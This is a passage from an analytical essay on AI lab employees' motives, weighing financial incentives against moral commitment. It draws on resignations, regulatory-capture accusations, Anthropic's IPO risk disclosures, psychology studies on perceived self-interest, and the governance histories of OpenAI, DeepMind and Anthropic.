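Two of Anthropic's senior researchers publicly supported parts of Coxon's warning while remaining at the company, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. If he is right, the people with the most equity are often the most worried. That counts against critics' suspicion that people who stay are rationalising their greed, at least if it means that their stake has made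 them complacent. It doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that they see the danger and stay for the money.

Coxon, who had little reason to flatter Anthropic staff, described them as willing to move to less interesting, lower-status work when the mission required it. That willingness is hard to explain by greed, but it could come from loyalty to colleagues as well as from moral commitment.

The timing of resignations and public criticism could help separate these motives. Resignations that cluster just after vesting dates would suggest that unvested equity had kept people in their jobs. Criticism that increases once staff can sell their vested shares would suggest that concern about the share price had kept them quiet. People who stayed because they thought they could do more good inside should leave when they lose influence, regardless of vesting dates.

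Staff who leave to warn the public also cannot be sure how many people they will reach. Fortune (2026) reports that Sharma's resignation post reached about 1 million views in 48 hours, Leike's drew 6.1 million and Coxon's passed 100 million within days, although Leike's and Coxon's warnings were similar. Former staff can have other kinds of influence. Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's head of policy research, founded AVERI, which works on independent audits of AI companies. Coxon's post asked other researchers to consider calling for different conditions, which they could do without giving up their jobs, and did not tell them to resign.

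## The charge that lab staff have ulterior motives

When AI lab staff talk about danger, critics often question their motives instead of their arguments. One charge is that staff who warn of catastrophe are advertising a powerful product or seeking rules that would hurt their rivals. The opposite charge is that staff who reassure the public, or who keep building systems they consider dangerous, have let salary and equity corrupt their judgement.

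### Who makes the charges

The best-known version of the advertising charge comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that a company shapes rules to protect itself instead of the public. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing".

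Sacks repeated the charge in November 2026, after Dario Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his objection that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while makers of small custom models can't. People outside the administration are suspicious too. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the labs may just want to "cement their market position", and Noah (2026), who wants regulation, warns in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

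Sacks has a financial interest too, because venture capitalists like him profit from start-ups, which he says Anthropic's lobbying damages. Anyone who dismisses Clark's fear because Clark owns shares should also discount Sacks's reassurance.

The opposite charge often comes from people who are very worried about AI. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, tells Anthropic's employees in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* to "stop deferring to Dario on politics". He thinks the company uses talk of safety to attract idealistic recruits, much as OpenAI once used its nonprofit structure. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays the accusation that Anthropic's real mission is commercial and strategic. Both complaints are mainly about the company and its leaders. When Samin advises staff to "think for yourself", he treats them as too trusting, which is a milder charge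 than greed.

Some critics seem to treat whatever lab staff say about risk as a sign of greed, whether they warn or reassure. On that view, an employee could avoid the charge only by saying nothing.

| What the employee does | Probability if money governs | Probability if moral commitment governs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Reassures | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| Says nothing | 30% | 50% | 0.6 |

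The numbers are invented, but each column of probabilities has to add up to 100%. If warnings and reassurance are both more likely from people governed by money, silence must be more likely from people governed by moral commitment. A critic who counts warnings and reassurance as signs of greed therefore has to count silence as a sign of conscience, and I doubt many critics would accept that.

The advertising charge also fits founders much better than engineers, who have better ways to get rich than writing about extinction. If a frightening essay raised a lab's value by 0.01%, Daniel's $5 million of shares would gain $500, while a founder's $10 billion of shares would gain $1 million.

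### What each charge predicts

Both charges make predictions that outsiders can sometimes check.

| Where to look | If warnings are advertising or capture | If staff have sold their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Before the field had much money | Few of these people warned | They warned, then went quiet as they got rich |
| After a person's stake is gone | Warnings stop | Warnings start or get louder |
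| In private | Less worried than in public | More worried than in public |
| Policies they support | Only those that hurt rivals more | None that would lower the company's value |

Some founders warned about AI early. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called it his "number 1 risk for this century" in a 2011 interview, when DeepMind was a small start-up and Google had not yet bought it. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Private papers from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that he and Altman also discussed the danger that year. These founders therefore can't have invented the fear to sell chatbots, though they may have found it useful later.

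Most staff have no such record, because they joined after the work became lucrative. The equivalent evidence for them would be what they wrote, studied or donated to before a lab offered them a job.

People with no lab shares hold the same fear. In May 2023, more than 100 professors of AI signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Most of them had no financial stake in a lab's share price, though they may have had other incentives, such as grants and attention.

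Several people have kept warning about AI after leaving a lab, when they had little to gain from advertising it. Jacob Coxon forfeited all his Anthropic equity and attacked the company. A year after leaving OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity, while he still owned OpenAI shares that his warnings were more likely to hurt than help. But former staff can gain readers, donors and new careers from their warnings, and those who stop worrying after they leave rarely say so. Jacob Hilton's case fits the other charge better, since he kept quiet about OpenAI until it released him from the agreement that threatened his shares.

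### Private statements

Evidence about what staff say in private is scarce and mostly second-hand. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting from late November 2026 that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely. They add that Amodei confirmed some of this. If the reporting is right, staff are at least as worried in private as their colleagues sound in public, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the public warnings were advertising. The reporting fits somewhat better with the charge that staff have sold their judgement, since people who hold these views are still going to work. But it appeared less than a week after Anthropic's listing, when most of the company's staff could not yet sell most of their shares, so any who talked to a reporter were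 taking a small risk with their own wealth.

Samin alleges that Clark talks about alignment in public, but that in private meetings with government officials, Anthropic's representatives sound little different from OpenAI's lobbyists on existential risk. He offers no transcripts and invites readers to ask the officials.

If Samin is right, Sacks is probably wrong about Anthropic's strategy. A company trying to capture its regulator through fear would need to frighten the regulator most of all. Playing up the danger to recruits and playing it down to officials would make sense as a way to hire idealists without getting regulated. Both accusations could be true only if Anthropic wanted some rules and not others.

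### Policies that would cost the company money

The policies people support are better evidence, because outsiders can work out who would pay for them. Sacks's arithmetic about fixed costs is sound. Suppose that assessments and audits cost every developer $30 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, the rules would cost it about 0.04% of its annual revenue, while a start-up with annual revenue of $60 million would lose half.

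The effect depends on who has to comply. Amodei rejected Sacks's accusation in October 2025, and *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company. Amodei pointed out that the main duties in a California transparency law that Anthropic had supported did not apply to companies with revenue under $500 million. For a company at that threshold, the same $30 million would be 6% of revenue, and smaller companies would pay nothing. His 2026 proposals also target frontier labs. Some safety advocates want rules for smaller models as well, because people can download them and strip out their safeguards. The further the rules extend to smaller models, the more they would help the largest labs, whatever the advocates intend.

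A compulsory wait is a much worse way to hurt start-ups than an audit. Only a lab that has just built a much stronger model has to wait, and its rivals can use those weeks to catch up. Anthropic's revenue grew by about $5 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. If a wait delayed a tenth of that growth, it would cost the company $500 million, over 16 times the audit bill in the example.

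But a lab gives up almost nothing by endorsing a law that Congress may never pass. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed slower development "even at a cost" in September 2026. Eleven weeks later there was no new law. Sacks had replied within a day that if the labs wanted to slow down, they should simply do it. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that they wanted exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

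His challenge is fair up to a point. A lab that slows down alone may just lose its lead to a less careful one, so refusing to go first does not prove bad faith. But a cartel and a safety agreement can look alike, since both involve competitors agreeing to do less. A cartel profits by restricting sales and raising prices, whereas a safety agreement could delay the training of new models and leave labs free to undercut one another on existing ones. An antitrust exemption that covered only such delays would satisfy a lab worried about safety but not one that wanted a cartel.

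Anthropic has also accepted some setbacks that no law required. Amodei wrote in November that it had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Its refusal to drop limits on military use led the government to label it a supply-chain risk, a decision it was still fighting in court that autumn. Companies don't usually sue a regulator they are trying to capture. If the strategy was to frighten Washington, it has gone badly. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes the current AI leaders as "a monumental political liability". Anthropic's decisions count against Sacks's charge, but founders and executives made them, so they reveal little about the engineers.

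Better evidence about employees comes from 2024, when more than 100 current and former staff of leading AI companies signed a letter urging California's governor to approve SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Staff of those companies who signed were supporting a rule their employer said would hurt the company. Signing required little of each person, as with most petitions, but neither charge gives a reason to expect it.

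### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

In the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned prospective investors that, without enough safeguards and oversight, advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that this concern exists "within our organization" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that a catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

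Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Mills, in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026), puts the section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's when it went public. Most of the section covers ordinary matters such as competition, computing costs and keeping staff.

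The State of AI, a news site, argues that the prospectus changed what Anthropic's warnings mean. Talking about existential risk had been a low-risk way to stand out from other labs, but a company is legally liable for what it tells investors. That is true, but American law lets investors sue over a serious risk that a prospectus leaves out or understates, and they hardly ever sue because a company warned them too much. Cynical executives would therefore include the warning as readily as frightened ones, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe.

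Anthropic's staff had made the warning even harder to omit. Weeks before the filing, Evan Hubinger had put the extinction risk above 10%, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) already included a joke about how the lawyers would handle it. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. With those figures public, leaving out the risk would have invited lawsuits.

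Mowshowitz observes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats the difficulty of controlling AI mostly as an everyday engineering matter. In his view, the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible, and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He thinks the company also plays down how much it would pay for safety.

If he is right, this counts against the advertising charge, because a prospectus is a sales document and a company that thought fear sold its products would have little reason to be brief about it there. The softer tone fits the opposite charge, that companies play down the danger, since investors might pay less for a company that said it had a one in ten chance of ending the world. Still, lawyers write most prospectuses in this flat style. Ortutay, who was less concerned with tone, describes the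 combination of AI's enormous risk and its potential as in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. The founders' letter in the filing does present the company as existing partly to avoid AI's dangers.

Extinction is also an odd risk to disclose to investors, because it should hardly affect which shares they choose. If everyone dies, Anthropic's stock is worthless, but so is everything else they could have bought. Smaller disasters matter far more to the share price, and Ortutay quotes the filing on how an accident at any lab could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation. The filing may discuss extinction briefly and regulation at length simply because regulation is the one that could leave Anthropic's shareholders worse off than other investors.

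The filing better supports the complaint that the company keeps building what it fears. Mills reports that Anthropic says in it that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan in the filing as using AI to improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. An executive who believed that a careful lab had to stay ahead could have approved both passages, and so could one who cared only about the share price.

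### How well people judge other people's motives

Psychologists have found that people often overestimate how strongly self-interest drives others. In a 1998 study, Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner asked students whether they would give blood, either for $15 or for nothing, and how many of their peers would. Payment raised the share who said yes from 63% to 73%. The students had guessed that the share would rise from 33% to 62%, an increase almost three times as large. Miller and Ratner also found that people overestimated how much smokers and non-smokers would disagree about restrictions on smoking.

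Brick and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, repeated both studies with about 1,600 American and British participants and again found that people exaggerated the influence of self-interest.

In a 1999 study, Chip Heath asked business students to predict how customer service staff at Citibank would rank eight motives for doing their job. The students put pay first and learning new things last. The staff put developing their skills first, learning new things third and pay seventh. Heath also cited a survey of about 500 prospective lawyers, in which 64% said they were drawn to law by its intellectual appeal or a long-standing interest. Only 12% thought the same of their peers, and 62% thought their peers were drawn by the money. Engineers who believe they joined an AI lab for its mission could easily make the same mistake and assume that their colleagues joined for the shares.

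A serious problem with this evidence is that it compares guesses about other people with what those people say about themselves. In 2000, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning tested students' predictions about a charity flower sale against their behaviour. Before the sale, 83% said they would buy a flower, and on average they expected 56% of their peers to. Only 43% did. The students' estimate of their peers looks too cynical only when compared with what those peers said they would do. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites this line of research as evidence that people predict others' generosity fairly accurately and overestimate their own. Some of Miller and Ratner's students may likewise have exaggerated their willingness to give blood without payment, which would make payment look less influential than it is.

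Some cues seem to mislead observers even when their judgements are checked against actual behaviour. In the experiments in *To know or not to know?* (2015), observers judged quite accurately how selfishly people would divide money, except that they thought people who had chosen to look at the payoffs first were much more selfish than they were. An engineer who asks detailed questions about vesting in her job interview could make the same bad impression.

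Observers can also judge mixed motives harshly. George Newman and Daylian Cain reported in 2014 that people thought worse of a man who volunteered at a homeless shelter to win over a woman who worked there than of a man who took a job at a coffee shop for the same reason. Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022) replicated this "tainted altruism" effect. The effect may help explain why a lab that talks about saving humanity attracts more accusations of hypocrisy than a company that says it wants to sell advertising, even when their engineers earn the same.

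This research is a reason to doubt one's suspicions about strangers. It doesn't show that money has little influence at AI labs, where the sums are in the millions of dollars rather than $15.

### When a motive matters

A speaker's motive matters less when listeners can check what the speaker says. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The announcement was both a warning and good advertising for Claude. Experts could examine the attack without settling whether Anthropic was being public-spirited, and they noted that it would need an impractical amount of computing power.

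"Our internal models are too dangerous to release" is a different kind of claim, because outsiders can't examine the models. They have to rely on testimony, and then the speaker's interests matter. Let *h* be the probability that an honest insider warns if the danger is real, and *f* the probability that she warns if it isn't. Let *b* be the probability that the speaker is someone who would warn whatever the truth. The strength of the warning as evidence of danger is then

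> likelihood ratio = (b + (1 − b)h) ÷ (b + (1 − b)f)

Suppose that *h* is 90%, *f* is 10%, and a listener initially puts the chance of serious danger at 20%. If the speaker is certainly honest, the ratio is 9 and the listener's estimate rises to 69%. If there is an even chance that she is advertising, the ratio is 1.7 and the estimate rises only to 30%. If she is certainly advertising, the estimate stays at 20%.

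It never falls below 20%. Proof that a person had a selfish reason to warn removes her warning from the evidence, but it isn't evidence of safety. It's a mistake to conclude that a claim is false because the people making it profit from it. Someone who heard a lab employee's reassurance and concluded that disaster must be near would be making the same mistake.

The direction of the speaker's interest matters as much as its strength. Suppose instead that there is an even chance she would offer reassurance whatever the truth, because she has shares to protect. A warning from her would still have the full likelihood ratio of 9, because she would give one only if she were honest. Her reassurance would lower the listener's estimate only from 20% to 13%, whereas reassurance from someone certain to be honest would lower it to 3%.

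The two charges therefore rest on opposite, untested assumptions about whether warnings raise or lower the value of a lab's shares. Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers can start to measure the effect. They could compare its share price with those of similar companies in the hours after staff publish warnings, leaving out days with other news. If the price usually falls, warnings from staff who own shares deserve more trust than Sacks gives them.

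Motives still matter a little for arguments that anyone can check. A speaker with a stake in the outcome may make only sound arguments but leave out those against her side. Listeners also have limited time, and knowing who profits helps them decide what to check first. Independent evaluators could turn some testimony into evidence that outsiders can use, which is one reason Amodei proposed placing them inside labs. Most of the public would then have to trust the evaluators, so their independence matters too, and Sacks has already questioned METR's.

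### Why disclosing a stake may not help

The obvious remedy is for lab staff to declare their shares whenever they talk about AI risk. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this kind of disclosure in an experiment they published in 2005. Participants briefly saw a jar of coins from a distance and estimated its value, earning more for accuracy. Advisers who had a better look at the jar suggested a figure to each participant. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Only some participants learned that their adviser earned more for a high estimate.

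| What the adviser was rewarded for | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high estimate, without disclosure | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high estimate, with disclosure | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical. Their average estimate was $6.02 below the advice, compared with $3.35 when they didn't know about the conflict. But the advisers had raised their figures by another $4.00, which more than offset the extra scepticism. Estimators who learned about the conflict earned less than those who didn't. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers expected the discount and exaggerated to compensate, and that disclosure also made them feel entitled to exaggerate because the other person had been warned.

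A researcher who begins a talk with "I own Anthropic shares, so bear that in mind" might feel similarly free to overstate her case. But the experiment involved strangers and a jar of coins, whereas a researcher who exaggerates in public can lose her reputation among people who know the subject.

Disclosure seems to work better when people can still get rid of the conflict. In experiments that Sunita Sah and Loewenstein published in 2014, advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest were more likely to avoid it if they would have to disclose it. A lab employee could do the same by selling her shares before testifying to a legislature, though most of Anthropic's staff will have to wait for the lock-up to end.

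## Founding missions under commercial pressure

Once a lab is several years old, outsiders can compare what its founders promised with what it did. OpenAI is the best-documented case, because a lawsuit by co-founder Elon Musk made many of the founders' private emails and notes public. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have not had to disclose comparable papers, so mixed motives among their founders would be harder to see.

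Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. He lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue. The advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours, PBS reports, and the judge adopted its verdict. According to Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026), the jurors did not reach his main claim, that the two men had abandoned the founding mission. The verdict therefore does not settle anyone's motives, and the founders' papers are much more useful for studying them.

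### Low pay and high ideals at OpenAI

Large financial rewards were part of the plan for OpenAI from the start. Altman suggested the lab to Musk in a May 2015 email, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He thought humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world and that the researchers get "startup-like compensation if it works".

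A month later Altman proposed to keep those rewards from distorting the researchers' judgement by giving them equity through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. Their gains would then be "uncorrelated to what they build", so a researcher would lose almost nothing if the lab delayed a dangerous model. Musk objected that Y Combinator stock on top of a nonprofit salary made the incentives less clear, and suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit.

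OpenAI's first staff took large pay cuts. The lab initially offered them $175,000 a year, then added $100,000 the day after its launch because DeepMind was reportedly preparing counteroffers. It also asked them to promise to ignore those offers. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, so his cash salary was 78% lower. Including the founding team's Y Combinator stock, valued at the lab's own rate, adds about $260,000 and reduces the cut to 57%. Some of that cut may reflect the appeal of working with the other researchers, but it is far larger than the 8% pay discount found among Swedish men in sustainable industries.

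Others found the pay cut harder to accept. In February 2016 Brockman wrote that Andrew Tulloch, who was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, was very close to joining OpenAI but worried about the money. The standard offer was $300,000, including a bonus. Tulloch stayed at Facebook until 2023. By then, OpenAI was paying people in its own equity. Ian Goodfellow, who was earning $765,000 at Google, mostly in stock, said money was not his main concern. He joined OpenAI in 2016 and returned to Google the following year.

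In a January 2018 email, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI lost people "pretty much only on comp". He also called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and said the lab must try its best to remain a nonprofit to keep it. A strong mission had attracted a small founding team for below-market pay, but could not attract everyone the growing lab wanted.

The founders also had private reservations about one of their public promises. In its first mission statement, OpenAI said it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. In January 2016, weeks after the launch, Sutskever told his co-founders that they should become less open as advanced AI got closer, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He wrote that sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." Brockman drafted a milder version for a *Wired* fact checker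 that March, so the reservations were not entirely secret. Still, Sutskever's email was a better guide to OpenAI's later conduct than the public promise was.

### Why the founders wanted investors

OpenAI's founders at first thought that progress toward artificial general intelligence depended mainly on ideas from top researchers, but they changed their minds. In June 2017 Sutskever reported that the smallest competitive computing cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger. A month later he wanted to go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 and thought the hardware for artificial general intelligence might cost up to $10 billion.

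Donations could not cover the $10 billion, which was about 73 times the $137 million that OpenAI (2024) reports receiving in total cash donations. Before the launch, Musk had told his colleagues to announce a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. His own contributions were less than a third of the $137 million. The shortfall from the announced $1 billion made it harder for OpenAI to keep its promise to be free of financial pressure.

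The founders' new belief about computing power seems to have been sincere, judging by messages they did not expect to publish. It was also convenient for them, since they would own shares in a for-profit company. They negotiated throughout the summer of 2017 over how to set one up. Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the equity and initial control.

On September 20 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk and Altman that they had "allowed the idea of financial return" two or three years away to drive their decisions. They had left Musk's demand for control unchallenged because they thought their equity was good enough. This is unusually direct evidence that financial incentives drive conduct, since the two men had little to gain from admitting it. But they admitted it while raising the objection they had been avoiding, which was that Musk could end up with absolute control over artificial general intelligence.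 He ended the talks within minutes. The prospect of wealth had delayed their objection but did not prevent it, even though objecting put a valuable deal at risk.

Fortune (2026) quotes a 2017 entry from Brockman's private notes in which he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". In May 2026 he testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

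That November, Brockman wrote that he could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit three months later, "it was a lie". OpenAI published longer extracts from the notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) and argued that Musk's lawyers had quoted them misleadingly. In these extracts, Brockman's first choice is a for-profit with appropriate controls, followed by a well-funded nonprofit, then quitting to start something else. He also records Sutskever's view that it would be morally wrong to force Musk out.

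The longer extracts weaken Musk's claim to have been defending the nonprofit. Notes of a September call show him planning a move to a for-profit company, while warning that they must not lose the "moral high ground". But the extracts don't explain away Brockman's question about $1 billion. I think Brockman wanted wealth, control and a good outcome for humanity, and preferred the structure that seemed to offer all three. Someone with those aims is hard to classify until they have to give one up. Each side also chose which notes to publicise, so counting the selfish and unselfish passages would be a poor way to measure Brockman's motives.

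These papers describe a few founders of OpenAI, which had about 55 staff at the time. The clearest evidence of what other employees thought is from January 2018, when the founders were considering raising money by selling digital tokens to the public. Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns". Ten days later Musk refused to support the sale because it would damage OpenAI's credibility, and Brockman said that the others had been moving towards the same view. The staff's objections may have contributed, but Musk, who had money and a veto, had his own reasons for opposing the sale.

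### From capped profits to ordinary shares

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. In March 2019 the remaining founders created a company whose investors and employees could earn a limited return, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It said the company needed billions of dollars for computing power and talent, and wanted to attract employees with "startup-like equity". Investors and staff signed agreements that the mission came first, even at the expense of their financial stake.

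Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, argued that the change made sense if OpenAI's leaders thought artificial general intelligence might arrive soon. They would then need money to have any influence over it, and the cap and the nonprofit board would be attempts to protect the mission. He also expected a lab with OpenAI's founding statement to attract people who thought it might arrive soon. The 2017 emails support his account of the leaders' reasoning. Because the founders already wanted to be rich in 2017, a changed belief about computing power and fear of Google explain the timing of the 2019 decision better than greed alone.

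Most of OpenAI's roughly 100 staff moved to the new company without a public revolt. For the first time, their wealth depended on the success of what they were building, a link Altman had proposed to avoid in 2015.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to replace its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation that issued ordinary shares. It said that investors putting in as much money as it now needed wanted conventional equity. Investors also had leverage over OpenAI. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that $6.6 billion raised in 2024 would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured.

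The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Twelve former employees filed a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit in April 2025, and other former staff joined a public letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May, after what the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes as "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. When OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, Delaware's conditions included these:

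- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model.

The nonprofit owns 26% of the new company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time, according to Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*. Gioino treats this as a loss of 74% of its control, but ownership and control are separate here, because a minority owner can still choose the directors. The financial effect depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Let *V* be the value available to all owners, and *C* the most that the old caps would have let investors and staff receive. Ignoring extra shares that the nonprofit may get later, it would have done better under the old caps if

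> V − C > 0.26V

The caps varied between investors, and their total is not public. If it was $500 billion, the nonprofit does better under the new arrangement unless the company's value exceeds about $676 billion. If the company is worth $500 billion, the nonprofit has $130 billion instead of nothing. If it is worth $2 trillion, the nonprofit has $520 billion instead of $1.5 trillion. OpenAI said in 2019 that, if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe investors and staff. If that happens, removing the caps will have moved an enormous sum from the nonprofit to shareholders, including employees.

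Competition for capital best explains why OpenAI's leaders wanted to restructure the company, and the involvement of the attorneys general explains why the nonprofit kept control. Former staff resisted publicly while current staff stayed relatively quiet, which fits the view that financial incentives better predict conduct. But current staff would also have risked their jobs by objecting, and many may have accepted that the company needed the capital.

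The nonprofit's control may be weaker in practice than on paper. In April 2026, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research suggesting that foundations protect a mission better when their directors are separate from the managers of the business. Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the letter to the attorneys general, also said that how OpenAI used the new structure could matter more than the structure's legal terms.

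### What the changes in wording reveal

Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the mission statements in the nonprofit's tax filings.

| Filing for | Main change |
|---|---|
| 2016 | First version: benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", help the world build safe AI, share plans openly |
| 2018 | Removes the promise to share plans openly |
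| 2021 | OpenAI will develop safe AI itself, where it had previously planned to help the world do so |
| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Keeps only the aim of ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" |

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, drew attention to the removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement. He wrote that the changes signalled that OpenAI prioritised profit over safety, and warned that it would be hard to hold boards accountable for a goal their mission did not mention. Gioino writes that "safely" had appeared in every earlier filing, but Willison shows that OpenAI added the word only in 2022. Earlier versions did mention safe AI, but in different wording.

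The timing of changes to OpenAI's mission statement makes its wording a poor guide to conduct. OpenAI still described itself as unconstrained by financial returns in five filings after it created a company to provide those returns. It added "safely" to the statement before losing almost half of its AGI safety specialists in 2024. The short version that alarmed Ebrahim had already appeared in 2019, at the start of OpenAI's announcement of the capped-profit company, followed by a promise to build safe AI. Delaware's conditions probably constrain the directors more than the word "safely" did, because an attorney general can enforce them.

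### DeepMind and the owner who paid the bills

DeepMind's founders sold their start-up to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. They got Google to promise not to use their technology for military purposes and to set up an ethics board. The journalist Hal Hodson reported in 2019 that a contract would give the board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created. Google never disclosed who was on the board, so outsiders could not check whether it was doing anything.

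DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence from Google. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, their ideas included a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company had written off £1.1 billion of its debt, so its founders had little bargaining power. They could have resigned, but starting again without Google's computers would have meant giving up most of their influence over the technology, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg stayed.

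The military promise lasted longer. Google applied a similar rule to the whole company in 2018, after the staff protest against Project Maven. In February 2025 it removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis, who had helped negotiate DeepMind's original terms, co-wrote the announcement, citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead.

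Some staff had already resisted Google's military work. *Time* reported that nearly 200 people at DeepMind, about 5% of its workforce, signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts. After Google dropped the pledge, the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 London staff were trying to join a union, and that at least five people had quit. The great majority of staff neither tried to unionize nor quit, at least in public.

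Direct financial gain is a weak explanation for the reversal. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google an AI contract worth up to $200 million. Even if paid in a single year, the full amount would have been about 0.06% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. Google may have expected much larger contracts later, but geopolitical competition and a changed belief about who should build military AI seem at least as likely to have caused the reversal. Hassabis may also have kept much the same beliefs but lost the power to insist on them.

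### Anthropic's early restraint and later change of policy

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until he left at the end of 2020. He and six others, most of them former colleagues there, founded Anthropic the next year. Amodei has denied the common claim that they left in protest at OpenAI's commercial deals. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue one's own with trusted people. This reason combines concern about safety with a wish for control. The group had worked at OpenAI for well over a year after it adopted a capped-profit structure in 2019, so that change had not been enough to make them quit.

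Anthropic's first important decision hurt it commercially. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became famous. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the model was by then closer to what others had already made public. Its founders had said they didn't want to speed up progress in AI, and for a time they acted accordingly. But nobody at Anthropic could have known how popular a chatbot would be, so they couldn't have known how much business they were giving up by waiting.

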